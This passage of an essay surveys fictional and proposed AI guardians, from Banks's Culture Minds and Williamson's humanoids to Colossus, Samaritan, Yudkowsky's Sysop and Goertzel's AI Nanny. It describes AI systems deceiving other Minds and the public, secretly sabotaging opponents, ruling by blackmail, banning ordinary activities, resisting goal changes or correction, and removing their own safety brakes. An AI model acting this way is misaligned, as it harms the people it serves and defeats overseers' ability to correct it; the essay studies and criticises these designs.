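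They let a group of Affronters seize Pittance, a hidden store of mothballed Culture warships. A Culture ship called the Attitude Adjuster joins the raid and wakes the sleeping fleet. The Culture Wiki's *Killing Time*, an article in a fan-written encyclopedia, says that the Attitude Adjuster tricked the ships' Minds. A Mind that has been asleep in a store has to rely on others for news, and a genuine Culture warship must have seemed a safe source. The woken ships are still loyal and their values are intact, but they fight for the wrong side because they have a false picture of what is going on.

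The plot also deceives the rest of the Culture. Ships and habitats voted on whether to fight the Idirans, but if the Affront appeared to have stolen a fleet and attacked, a vote on fighting back would be close to a formality. The conspirators would then have made a decision that belonged to trillions of people. Fetlińska cites the critic David Pattie's remark that the Minds play out the novel's main plot over the heads of its humans, which also applies to the novel's politics.

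A warship, the Killing Time, exposes the theft. It sends a small craft to check on the store, and Pittance's defences, now under enemy control, destroy the craft. The Killing Time leaves at once to spread the news, then asks permission to take revenge. According to TV Tropes, it also asks other ships to keep a copy of its mind, because it will probably not survive the attack.

When the Killing Time reaches the stolen fleet, the Attitude Adjuster has the duped ships imitate it, but the Killing Time soon finds the real one and reaches into its mind with an effector, a device for manipulating machines or brains from a distance. It looks for the names of the other conspirators and tries to get the attack called off, without success. It then makes the Attitude Adjuster face its responsibility for a crime that could kill billions, and the Attitude Adjuster kills itself by turning its engine fields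 on its own Mind. The Killing Time then destroys three more of the Pittance ships, although their Minds were guilty only of believing a colleague.

The rest of the fleet is still on its way to the Excession when it meets the Sleeper Service, a huge General Systems Vehicle. The Culture classes this ship as Eccentric, meaning that it has more or less dropped out. For decades it has carried passengers in suspended animation and arranged them in elaborate tableaux. Like Mawhrin-Skel, it is less of a misfit than it appears, and TV Tropes describes it as a Special Circumstances ship that is mostly pretending. When the Gang sends for it, it first demands that a human named Genar-Hofoen come aboard to make peace with his former lover. Then it converts its spare mass into engine, reaches about 233,000 times the speed of light and leaves behind the ship assigned to watch it.

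The Sleeper Service has also secretly built more than 80,000 warships, which it controls remotely. Thousands of the smaller ones could each kill a planet. According to The Culture Wiki's *Excession*, the stolen fleet is then no longer a threat. But the Excession sends out a wave of destructive energy that no number of ships can stop. In desperation, the Sleeper Service transmits a complete copy of its mind into the Excession, including what it knows about the conspiracy. The wave halts, the Excession vanishes, and the short war with the Affront ends.

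The ending is less reassuring than it sounds, because one Mind had built a fleet capable of destroying thousands of planets and hardly anyone knew. It used the fleet to prevent a war, but it could have hidden the fleet just as easily if it had belonged to the conspiracy.

Accounts of the novel differ on how far the conspiracy spread. Fetlińska attributes it to the Interesting Times Gang as a whole, while The Culture Wiki blames only some of its members. The wiki's version fits the plot better, because the Gang also sent for the ship that stopped the stolen fleet. It is also uncomfortable, because it means honest Minds worked on the emergency beside conspirators and didn't see what they were doing.

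The Minds had plenty of rules. TV Tropes cites a line in the novel about a steering committee's report on "allowed subterfuges" in emergencies, which the Culture apparently drew up after the Azad affair. But the reviewer Allbery observes that some Minds may bypass all the rules because of their past reputation, and that the Minds also use private channels and forward one another's mail. A good record is a sensible reason to trust a Mind with a small exception, but not to stop checking on it, because a Mind that wanted to start a war could exploit its reputation.

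The conspirators are "apparently punished", according to TV Tropes. The Affront carry on as before, so their victims gain nothing from the plot. One of the Minds, the Anticipation of a New Lover's Arrival, accuses the others of behaving like ancient kings fighting over gold and rubies. All this is hard to reconcile with the idea that Minds are too intelligent to be tempted. The conspirators share the Culture's objection to torture and go rogue because they are certain they are right, so they don't seem to be misaligned in any simple way.

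### The shunning of the Grey Area

The Minds could catch conspirators and other criminals much more easily if they read people's thoughts. A Mind can read or edit a human brain with very little effort, so the Minds treat doing so as taking advantage of the weak. TV Tropes reports that they compare it to bestiality.

One ship in *Excession*, the Grey Area, does it anyway, searching the memories of people who have committed atrocities and escaped justice. It makes a retired soldier who took part in a genocide live through the deaths of his victims. Each death feels as if it lasts for days, but he wakes to find that only seconds have passed, and then the next one begins. This continues until his hearts give out.

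The other Minds refuse to use the ship's chosen name and call it Meatfucker. Some argue about whether it still belongs to the Culture. But they don't seriously try to stop it, and its only punishment for torturing a man to death is to be insulted and shunned.

Still, the taboo against reading minds probably does a lot of good among the Minds that accept it, because it leaves humans one place, their own thoughts, where nobody is watching. It is much weaker between machines. The Killing Time, for example, searches the Attitude Adjuster's mind, drives it to suicide and goes straight back to its duties.

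### Swarms, smatter and the Iln machine

The Culture calls a runaway self-copying machine a hegemonising swarm. Banks's essay treats these swarms as rare accidents that cleverer beings can put right, but by *Surface Detail* (2010) the Culture has a permanent service to fight them, a section of Contact called Restoria. This suggests that swarms keep occurring.

In the novel, Restoria is dealing with smatter, a lesser kind of self-copying infestation, in the Tsungarial Disk, a vast collection of ancient automated factories. The smatter is manageable. The greater danger comes from other people, who use the factories to build a fleet of warships while Restoria concentrates on the smatter.

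The fleet is meant to destroy the computers that run artificial Hells, in which several civilisations torture the recorded minds of their dead. The Culture hates the Hells, but it has stayed out of the simulated war over their future and promised to accept the result. When the real attack comes, Culture agents arrange for it to succeed while pretending to try to stop it. The end of the Hells is hard to regret, but anyone who relied on the Culture's promise or its willingness to stop an illegal fleet would have learned that both depended on whether it liked the target.

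The ancient machine in *Matter* (2008) doesn't copy itself, but it is as single-minded as any swarm. It is a weapon of the Iln, a long-dead race that destroyed more than 2,000 of the galaxy's roughly 4,000 Shellworlds, artificial planets made of nested spheres. The Oct, a species that claims descent from the Shellworlds' builders, find the machine while digging in a buried city on the ninth level of Sursamen, a surviving Shellworld, and mistake it for one of those builders.

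The Culture is slow to discover this because it has no jurisdiction over Sursamen, whose guardians are a hierarchy of more advanced species headed by the Morthanveld. It suspects that the Oct are up to something, so it asks Djan Seriy Anaplian to investigate. She is a Special Circumstances agent who was born on Sursamen and is on her way home to mourn her father. Out of diplomacy, she has had most of her combat enhancements switched off for the trip, but she turns most of them back on.

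She arrives too late to prevent the machine's release. It thanks the diggers for their help and kills everyone nearby with a small nuclear explosion. Then it heads for the planet's core, where it plans to make antimatter and blow Sursamen apart.

Other species' security measures hinder the pursuit. Anaplian's ship, the Liveware Problem, is heavily damaged on its way down by the weapons of another guardian species. At the core, the Iln machine has captured a Morthanveld guard ship and twelve drones that the Morthanveld had secretly placed there. As at Pittance, the attacker has taken control of weapons meant for protection. The Liveware Problem destroys itself to eliminate the guard ship. Anaplian's brother Ferbin sacrifices himself, which convinces the machine that the humans are harmless and lets Anaplian get close. Though horribly injured, she detonates the grain of antimatter in her skull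 that powers her enhanced body.

| Threat | Who noticed | What stopped it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of a stranded Mind | The Culture, at once | An alien barrier, confusion among the hunters, one agent | Nearly everyone in both hunting parties |
| Theft of the Pittance fleet | One suspicious warship | That ship, then a secret fleet | At least four warships and a short war |
| Mind-reading by the Grey Area | The other Minds | Nothing | At least one man tortured to death |
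| Smatter in the Tsungarial Disk | Restoria | Restoria's crews hold it in check | Attention that a secret fleet also needed |
| The Iln machine | A small team, after its release | An agent who blew herself up | Many diggers, a ship and most of the team |

Most of these successes are narrow. The Culture's great advantage in intelligence and firepower gives it surprisingly little early warning, partly because the danger often begins where the Culture is not looking or among Minds it already trusts.

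### Must a single-minded machine lose?

Banks's argument that a "more rounded wit" will beat the swarm is about character as much as strength. Because the swarm's opponents have many interests, they can look at a problem from several sides and try something that a swarm, which only ever pursues one aim, would never think of.

This argument has some merit. If all the copies run the same program, they share its flaws, and an opponent who finds one flaw can defeat a billion machines with the same trick. A swarm that started by accident may also have no designer to fix the flaw. Anaplian's victory offers some support too, since the Iln machine loses by misjudging what a desperate person might do.

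But finding the flaw takes time, and delay helps anything that is doubling. In the earlier example, a one-kilogram machine makes copies whose total weight doubles every day. Suppose the defenders can destroy a million tonnes after each doubling. If they begin after 29 days, when the copies weigh about 540,000 tonnes, they finish in two days. If they begin one day later, the copies weigh about 1.07 million tonnes, and the defenders never catch up because each doubling adds more than they can destroy.

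Weapons a thousand times as powerful would delay that deadline by only ten days. Finding the swarm one day earlier helps as much as doubling the arsenal. Restoria therefore probably does more to keep the galaxy safe than the rounded wit, provided it has people or instruments in the right places.

The defenders could multiply too, since the Culture can build ships that build other ships. But a society that also wants concerts, parkland and good relations with its neighbours will put only part of its resources into fighting, while a swarm puts in everything, which gives the swarm an advantage in a pure race to grow. Banks's defenders therefore need to start with more or better ships, or to hear about the swarm early. The Culture usually has this head start because it is already old, rich and spread across the galaxy when a swarm appears, but a young civilisation facing its first self-copying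 machine might not have one.

The Culture is not always the stronger side. Banks invented the term Outside Context Problem for a danger that a society can't imagine until it arrives, such as a steam-driven iron ship appearing off an island whose people have only recently got used to being in charge. The Excession is this kind of problem for the Culture. The Minds can't understand it or fight it, and they survive because it stops attacking. If it had wanted to turn the galaxy into copies of itself, the Minds' wider interests would not obviously have helped them.

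Banks could reply that his galaxy is very old and full of different peoples, so the swarms must have kept losing. This is weaker evidence of the defenders' strength than it looks, because nobody would be left to study the history of a galaxy where a swarm had won. Any surviving historian would find that the swarms had always lost, even if the defenders had only been lucky.

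## How do guardians go wrong in other fiction?

Banks relies on his Minds' character to keep them decent. Most other writers who imagine guardians start from a well-intentioned instruction and work out what a powerful machine would do with it. These stories usually end badly, partly because a guardian that quietly did its job would make a dull plot.

### Robots that forbid almost everything

The humanoids in Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) have about the broadest instruction possible. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They are small, graceful black robots, all controlled by a single brain on a distant planet. Underhill, who sells clumsier robots in a small town, finds a humanoid in his office with a contract that would sign over his property in exchange for its service. When he says he would prefer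 to take care of himself, it tells him that the Prime Directive makes this impossible.

The humanoids put protection before obedience, although their slogan lists obedience first, and they can find danger almost anywhere they look. After Underhill drives into cross traffic, a humanoid says that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that nobody will need police once the humanoids supervise everyone completely. *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) notes that they also forbid Underhill's wife to cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, and to read novels, because novels are about unhappy people in dangerous situations.

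Suppose cooking one dinner carries a one-in-a-million chance of a serious burn. A cook weighs this risk against the pleasure of making the meal. The humanoids count only the burn, so they would ban cooking even if the chance were one in a billion. More intelligence would not correct this, because they already judge the risk correctly, but their instruction gives them no benefit to weigh against it.

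The humanoids rarely need force. One assures Underhill that it cannot injure anyone except to prevent a greater injury to someone else, and they take over through free trials, contracts and bankruptcies. Stoddard reports that they operate on the brains of people who still object, removing the impulse to rebel and even the memory of rebelling. Their inventor, Sledge, has spent decades running from them. Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands* recounts how his device for switching off the Prime Directive fails, after which the humanoids tell him that a tumour made him believe he was their creator. They treat complaints as symptoms of illness, even though complaints are the best evidence that a guardian has misunderstood its job.

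Williamson told Tibbetts in *Wonder's Child*, a 1983 interview, that the humanoids remove the threat of interplanetary war but bring "complete mental and physical stagnation". The Libertarian Futurist Society (2007) describes bans on whole professions and fields of study in the sequel, *The Humanoids*, and a drug called Euphoride that returns unhappy people to the mental state of childhood. Williamson did not want people to give up machines, though. In *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, McCaffery (1991) quotes him calling any utopia without technology "simply wrongheaded".

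### Machines that steer in secret

Stoddard points out that Isaac Asimov gave his robots nearly the same orders but drew a much happier picture. Under Asimov's First Law of Robotics, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders that don't conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two.

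In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950), enormous computers called Machines plan the world economy under these laws. By 2052, according to Deseret News (2026), the Machines have eliminated famine and unemployment but have begun to make small errors. When Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks them why, they answer, "The matter admits of no explanation." According to Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*, humans cannot check the Machines on their own because earlier computers helped to build them.

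Byerley finds that the errors are connected with the Society for Humanity, an association of powerful executives who oppose planning by the Machines, and he suspects sabotage. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin instead explains that the Machines apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, so they may harm one person slightly if everyone else gains. They have also concluded that humanity can't do without them, so weakening their opponents protects humanity. Stoddard observes that every error leaves these executives with less money and political influence.

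This persecution is very mild, far gentler than brain surgery. But it depends on secrecy, since executives who knew that a Machine was giving them bad advice would stop taking it. Calvin's theory is also very difficult to test, because the Machines would produce much the same pattern of errors if they cared chiefly about their own survival. Asimov put self-protection third among his laws, and the Machines' reasoning in effect moves it to first.

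Asimov was fairly relaxed about this. In *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov* (Ingersoll, 1987), he said in 1976 that people who build robots will know enough to build in safeguards, and that machines intelligent enough to replace humans should replace them. He also warned against inferring an author's beliefs from a plot. After he had written dozens of stories in which the Three Laws kept people safe, somebody asked him for the ultimate robot story, and he wrote one in which robots get round the laws. When fans complained, he replied that he had thought of a dramatic story and wasn't going to let his own beliefs get in its way.

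Stoddard attributes the difference between the two writers to politics. Asimov's Machines resemble government agencies as American liberals of the time saw them, obedient and efficient, while the humanoids resemble the same agencies as conservatives saw them. The explanation is persuasive because the two sets of rules are too similar to account for why the Machines leave readers hopeful and the humanoids leave them frightened. The explanation also suggests people will disagree about a real guardian even when they agree on what it does.

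### Peace by threat

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and its 1970 film adaptation, Charles Forbin designs a computer, also called Colossus, to run American defence, including its nuclear missiles. A University of Sydney blog post on the film (2022) sums up Colossus's instruction as preventing war. Colossus soon detects Guardian, a Soviet computer with the same instruction, and the two join forces. In the film, when the two governments cut the link between the computers, the computers launch missiles to force the governments to restore it.

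From then on, Colossus rules by blackmail. HiLobrow's *KLAATU YOU (41)* notes how readily the scientists conclude that they had better obey it. *Colossus*, an academic analysis of the film, describes the computer ordering summary executions of people it considers disobedient or unnecessary.

The reasoning behind this has some logic. Governments start wars, so a computer that can only advise them can't guarantee peace. A computer that controls the missiles can, if everyone believes it will use them, and the surest way to convince them is to use a few. An instruction to prevent war, with no other limits, doesn't rule out killing several thousand people to do it. SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* calls the two computers' decisions "logical yet horrifying".

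The designers also sealed Colossus inside a mountain so that no enemy could disable it, but that keeps the designers out too. Every guardian with enemies has this problem. If its makers leave a way to switch it off, a thief or a hostile government may find it, but if they leave none, they can't correct their own errors. Guardian might have checked Colossus, its American rival, if the two had wanted different things.

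Hackaday (2024) remarks that Colossus and Guardian are unusual among fictional peacekeeping computers because they appear to succeed. Judged only by the absence of war, theirs would be one of the best guardianships in fiction. But in the 1974 sequel, *The Fall of Colossus*, as the publisher Hachette describes it, surveillance is constant, art and abstract creation are illegal, and a sect worships the computer as a god. It is hard to see how art could cause a war, so Colossus may ban it because it regards any independent thought as a possible beginning of resistance. In that case, preventing war has come to include preventing opposition to Colossus.

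### The Three Laws taken literally

Roger Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and published it online in 2002. In the novel, a programmer named Lawrence tries to build an AI that can pass for human and gives it Asimov's laws, but the result is more like a god. According to Goodreads, the machine takes the laws literally. It makes everyone immortal because letting people die would be allowing harm through inaction, and it instantly supplies whatever anyone asks for because it treats requests as orders.

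Life under Prime Intellect is therefore almost the reverse of life under the humanoids. Prime Intellect can repair any injury, so it has no reason to hide the kitchen knives and can permit nearly everything. Caroline, the heroine, still finds no meaning in effortless immortality, and feels less empty only in moments of violent exhibitionism. The laws do not cover meaning. She can ask Prime Intellect for danger or difficulty, but she knows it is only playing along.

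An instruction that merely irritates the people it protects can be lethal to others. Prime Intellect gets rid of alien life because it counts it as a possible threat to humans. The First Law protects human beings and assigns no value to anyone else, so even a remote chance that a distant species might one day harm a human outweighs that species' existence. The humanoids reason the same way about driving, but Prime Intellect applies this reasoning to whole living worlds. No human ordered the destruction, and the victims could not appeal because only humans can give Prime Intellect orders.

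In a later note, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams blames the programmer, Lawrence, who he says did not know about later research into goal systems that might prevent a "Second Law lock-out". The phrase suggests a machine whose maker can no longer order it to change. Asimov's ranking of the laws makes that likely, because the Second Law yields to the First. If Prime Intellect believes that changing its laws would expose people to harm, it must refuse, and its reason to refuse grows stronger as it does more good.

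### One commandment

In Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), an AI called the Eschaton emerges in the twenty-first century and, according to Strange Horizons, instantly removes ninety per cent of humanity from the Earth and scatters them across thousands of light years. It then leaves them to develop as they please, under a single rule carved on monuments: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone." Nobody may send ships or messages into the past where they could affect the Eschaton's own history, because doing so might prevent it from ever existing.

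The Eschaton's only law has real advantages as a rule for people to live under. Everybody knows it, few people have any reason to break it, and enforcing it does not require monitoring their daily lives. But the penalties listed by Fourmilab range from objects flung at planets at close to the speed of light to artificial supernovae that sterilise a whole neighbourhood of stars. Most of the people killed would never have heard of the offence. Kara.Reviews calls the Eschaton "capricious and unknowable". That seems a little unfair to an AI that publishes its only law, though the roughly nine billion people it moved without asking might agree with the description.

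The plot centres on a threat that the rule doesn't cover. A travelling swarm of minds called the Festival arrives at a backward colony of the New Republic, a state modelled on old Russia, and offers its people anything they want in return for stories. It pays with cornucopia machines, which can manufacture almost anything. Black Gate's *You Will Know—Singularity!* compares them to a genie that grants people exactly what they wish for without protecting them from the implications. The colony falls into chaos, but the Eschaton takes notice only of the New Republic's response, a battle fleet that plans to gain an advantage by travelling in time.

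The Eschaton had no obligation to protect the colonists. It guards its own past, and humans benefit because they share that past and would vanish with it. Where their interests differ, as they do over cornucopia machines, people have to manage without its help. This at least leaves them free, and a government that had prepared its people for new technology might have coped far better than the New Republic.

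### A defence that strands whole planets

In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), physics limits intelligence. The galaxy is divided into zones, and Reactor's *The Net of a Million Lies* (2009) explains that the ability to think increases with distance from the centre. True AI and faster-than-light travel are impossible in the Slow Zone but possible farther out, in the Beyond. Godlike intelligences called Powers live past the Beyond.

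Researchers from the Beyond open an ancient archive and release a malignant Power, the Blight, which conquers thousands of worlds by enslaving their natural and artificial minds. A ship that escapes the disaster carries the only known defence, Countermeasure. The story never shows readers any instructions given to Countermeasure. Its one purpose is to stop the Blight, which it does by pushing the Slow Zone outward until the Blight is inside it and can no longer think well enough to be dangerous.

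Countermeasure disables every advanced mind in the region, so it doesn't have to find the Blight's agents or tell them from its victims. That task might be hopeless, because the Blight can take over any mind it meets. Ships can no longer travel faster than light, and civilisations that relied on intelligent machines lose them. A ship ten light years from port that could manage a tenth of the speed of light would need a century to get home, and few of its passengers would have prepared for such a long journey.

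Kara.Reviews observes that the heroes indirectly kill billions and strand planets in the Slow Zone, and judges that this was probably not moral but probably necessary. The case for necessity is strong if the Blight would otherwise have taken the rest of the Beyond. But only the people who used Countermeasure weighed the two outcomes, and they did so in a hurry. Nobody could have consulted the people on the sacrificed planets without also warning the Blight. Its owners can also use such a crude defence only once, at the last moment, after they have failed to keep the archive shut.

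### The Machine and Samaritan

The American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) compares two guardians with similar powers and almost opposite designs. Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, builds the Machine for the government to prevent terrorist attacks. It watches everyone in the country through existing phone networks, GPS satellites and surveillance cameras, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*.

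Finch worries about what officials would do with such a tool, so he designs the Machine to give out only a person's Social Security number, and humans have to discover what is wrong. The government receives the numbers that concern terrorism. Finch receives the "irrelevant" ones, which concern ordinary violent crimes, and he and his colleagues must find out whether each person is a future victim or killer. Neither officials nor Finch can search the Machine for political enemies.

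TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses Reflect on the Drama's Journey* describes Samaritan, the series' rival AI, as "an open system from the start". Its operators can ask it about anybody and get an answer. The greater accountability this seems to offer does not last. When Samaritan comes online and asks for commands, its chief operator, Greer, asks what its commands are for him. Jonathan Nolan and Greg Plageman, who ran the series, told io9 in *Forget Skynet* that they wanted to show an AI takeover most people don't know is happening. By the end of the fourth season, Samaritan's agents are killing people it considers disruptive, in what it calls a correction.

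| | The Machine | Samaritan |
|---|---|---|
| What it tells its users | A number, with no explanation | Whatever they ask |
| Who can direct it | Almost nobody | Its operators, until they defer to it |
| Who decides what to do | People who investigate each case | Increasingly, Samaritan |

The Machine's design protects people from its users much more than from the Machine itself. According to Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*, the Machine develops a more autonomous identity over three seasons and begins to speak through a human agent, Root. At one point it gives Finch's team the number of a congressman whose death would prevent the government from adopting Samaritan. The team refuses to kill him, so Samaritan goes into operation and a great many people die. The Machine may well have been right about the consequences, but because it could only provide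 a number, humans who thought murder was wrong still made the final decision.

The producers of *Person of Interest* never claimed that Finch had solved the problem of making a machine care. In an interview that the Electronic Frontier Foundation reproduced in *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, one of them says only that Finch "supposed" his AI was sympathetic to humankind, and asks what would happen if someone built one without that concern. Samaritan is such an AI, and for a while it wins, driving Finch's Machine into a briefcase that holds just enough of it to regrow. Nolan told TVLine, in *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections* (2015), that the next season would deal with whether it would still be the same Machine when its friends turned it back on. Anyone who restored a damaged guardian from a backup would face the same question.

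### Broad duties and narrow ones

A guardian with a broad duty can respond to dangers its makers never thought of, but it has to decide what counts as harm. If it decides badly, it may interfere in every part of life. The humanoids would certainly have stopped the cornucopia machines, but they would also have stopped the telephones if they had thought calls made people unhappy. A narrow duty is much easier to understand and live under, but it leaves every other danger to somebody else. Tegmark's gatekeeper forbids only a second superintelligence, so it could let a nuclear war happen without breaking its instructions.

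A middle course, which starts with a narrow ban and adds the other disasters one at a time, requires more surveillance and judgement with each addition. A guardian that forbids time travel needs to watch starships, but one that also forbids engineered plagues has to look inside laboratories and judge what it finds there. The list would also be out of date as soon as somebody invented a new dangerous technology. If the guardian may extend the list itself, it has a broad duty, and if people must approve each extension, they may be too slow.

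A guardian with a narrow aim can still interfere widely if its methods aren't limited. Colossus only had to prevent war, but it ended up banning art, because almost anything people do could eventually lead to a war or to an attempt to switch it off. The Machine watches as much as Samaritan does, but for most of the series it can act only by telling a few people where to look, and they can ignore it. That restraint is the main reason to prefer the Machine, and also a large part of why it loses to Samaritan. A society that wanted a guardian like the Machine would have to stop anyone else from building an unrestrained one, and doing so would itself take a fairly powerful guardian.

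## How would a single AI guardian be designed and put in power?

Unlike novelists, people who seriously propose an AI guardian have to explain what goals it would have and how it would come to power. Early proposals dealt mainly with its goals and limits, and the debate over how it would take power came later.

### Yudkowsky's Sysop

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the oldest of these proposals in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He uses "Friendly AI" to mean a system that benefits humans and doesn't harm them, even after it has improved itself far beyond human ability. If people built one, he thought it would probably become a Sysop (short for system operator), a single operating system underlying all the matter in the Solar System, and later all of human space.

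On an ordinary computer, the operating system decides which programs may write to which parts of the memory. The Sysop would do much the same for physical objects. People could do anything they liked with the matter they controlled, but if someone tried to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, the controls would return an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky concedes that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but he wanted to show that an all-powerful guardian need not be meddlesome. Everyone alive at the start would own an equal share of the Solar System. Anyone who created a new person would have to give that person enough computing power to live on, because otherwise people who copied themselves at computer speed could reduce humanity to poverty in seconds.

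Yudkowsky's argument for having only one AI guardian starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are software and live in independent communities called polises. He asks why no polis ever attacks another. If attack is easier than defence at the limits of technology, a single aggressor could destroy everyone not already protected by a superintelligence. He compares creating new AIs to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If one new AI in a hundred were an aggressor, the chance that none of the first 300 was one would be about 5 per cent.

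If defence is easier instead, the rulers of an evil polis could create and torture trillions of people behind walls nobody could breach. A Sysop would prevent both disasters, because every community would run on top of it and it would step in when someone tried to abuse another mind.

This is a good argument against having many unsupervised superintelligences but a weaker one for a Sysop, because even a single superintelligence could turn out badly. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about that risk because he thought that power corrupts humans for evolutionary reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI. He therefore saw no good reason for a Friendly AI not to become superintelligent as fast as it could, though he said this conclusion depended entirely on his being right about corruption.

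The Sysop was also more a prediction than a design. Yudkowsky insisted that the programmers should not decide whether their AI became one. They would give it the right values, and it would work out from the facts whether a single operating system would best serve those values. If someone showed that no single entity could safely be trusted with so much power, a Friendly AI should choose many independent civilisations instead. This is modest of the programmers, but they would have to switch on the AI without knowing what kind of government it would set up.

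Yudkowsky did propose a brake for the period when the AI was still growing. A program would count the AI's improvements to itself. If the AI normally made 1,000 a day, it would stop improving itself after making 50,000 without a programmer's approval, and would shut down at 51,000 if it carried on. He called this a makeshift measure. A more mature AI might notice the brake and remove it as a bug, so it would have to understand the reason for the pause and agree with it.

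### What Yudkowsky came to think

According to the blog post *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), Yudkowsky presented the Sysop to an audience of five at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) writes that he used to be a libertarian who ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but that after more thought he was no longer sure. This looks like a retreat from the Sysop, whose main job was to enforce consent. He suspected that a world where nobody ever affected anyone else without permission would lose much of human nature, including some of the good parts. Babies are a hard case for a strict rule of consent, because a six-month-old has no wish to become a human adult. A guardian that served only the infant's own wishes might let it grow into something else.

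Yudkowsky's 2004 paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposes that, instead of following a fixed rule, the AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so an AI acting on what Fred wants would give him box B. The guardian AI would make the same kind of inference for all of humanity, on much harder questions. Its programmers could switch it off before the final launch but could not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it.

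The paper also explains why Yudkowsky distrusted lists of good principles, even wise ones. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and an AI given only ten of them would override the rest. His example is "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect life with no regard for liberty. But he thought this outcome unlikely, because people careless enough to rely on a short list would probably make a worse technical mistake first and get everyone killed.

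He thought one advantage of the new plan was that humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god", although he added that even this would be better than being dead. By January 2009 he had thought more about life under such a god. In *Free to Optimize*, an AI wants you to have at least a million dollars this year. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by your own efforts, so it gives you $250. If you had done nothing all year, it would have given you the whole million, so your work made no difference to the result. A second AI gives you a million dollars whatever you do, and you earn another $999,750 yourself. The second AI has given you 4,000 times as much money, but it leaves you in control of how well you do.

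The same problem affects any guardian that guarantees outcomes. If it ensures that no expedition ends in death, a climber's skill stops mattering. Yudkowsky's tentative answer was to improve the rules of the world and keep them simple and stable, so that people could plan around them as they do with gravity, instead of pleading for exceptions. The Sysop's error message would be a rule of this kind if the Sysop did nothing else.

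*What I Think, If Not Why* repeats that responsible programmers would not build an AI to value "a bag of things" they happen to approve of, such as libertarianism or socialism. Yudkowsky no longer expects anyone to get this right in time. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* contrasts his wish as a young man to build a global guardian with his call in 2025 for a global ban on superintelligence.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

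In 2004 Yudkowsky hoped that his AI would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, wanted the same thing from a less intelligent machine. He argues that nobody can halt technological progress, and that human agencies are falling behind in monitoring it. Meanwhile, it lets small groups do ever more damage with less money and skill, and he gives the example of a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists teaming up with terrorists. He considers a permanent ban on new technology undesirable, and says nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably turn out well. He thinks a guardian of limited intelligence would be much easier to build, and could keep the world stable while people worked on making superhuman AI safe.

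Goertzel describes the Nanny's intelligence as only somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. That is a bigger gap than it sounds, since no ape has ever supervised a zoo. The Nanny would be connected to powerful surveillance systems, online and in the physical world. It would control a huge number of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in people's homes. It would also have an explicit set of goals, and would choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve them. Its makers would program in the following:

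- a strong inhibition against changing these goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a duty to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of common goods such as food, water and housing
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its other jobs
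- a strong inhibition against doing anything whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance
- a duty to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

This is a much broader job than stopping catastrophes. An AI that has to help abolish involuntary death has a reason to interfere with diets, mountaineering and motorcycles, much as Williamson's humanoids do. The inhibition against doing what a strong majority opposes would probably stop it from banning motorcycles outright, but it offers little protection to minorities or even to fairly large majorities. If a strong majority means two thirds, the Nanny could do something that five billion of eight billion people opposed.

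The duty to hand over power also conflicts with the duty to suppress dangerous technology. Someone has to develop the more intelligent successor during those 200 years, and an unfinished successor is the kind of machine the Nanny exists to prevent. The Nanny would have to allow the research and judge at every stage whether it had become too dangerous. Goertzel picked 200 years for convenience. If people solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which he thinks a healthy and comfortable population could tolerate. If they hadn't solved it after 200, they could launch the Nanny again.

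The most serious difficulty is correcting a mistake in the goals. Because the Nanny resists changes to them, its makers can't simply repair an error they notice later. They can only point it out and hope the Nanny accepts the correction. Goertzel admits that the Nanny might also misunderstand the instruction to keep an open mind, and calls this a tough problem with no perfect solution. His complete answer to the objection that somebody might discover a fatal flaw in the whole approach shortly after the launch is "Oops". The Nanny is therefore not corrigible, because people can advise it but can't give it orders.

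Like Yudkowsky in 2001, Goertzel thinks that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy. Steve Omohundro argues in a well-known paper that almost any AI with goals would seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this argument is mainly evolutionary and applies to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, which the Nanny wouldn't have. He seems to dismiss the argument too quickly, because power can be useful to an AI even without rivals. The Nanny also has a particular reason to want more of it, since any laboratory it can't see into might threaten its other duties.

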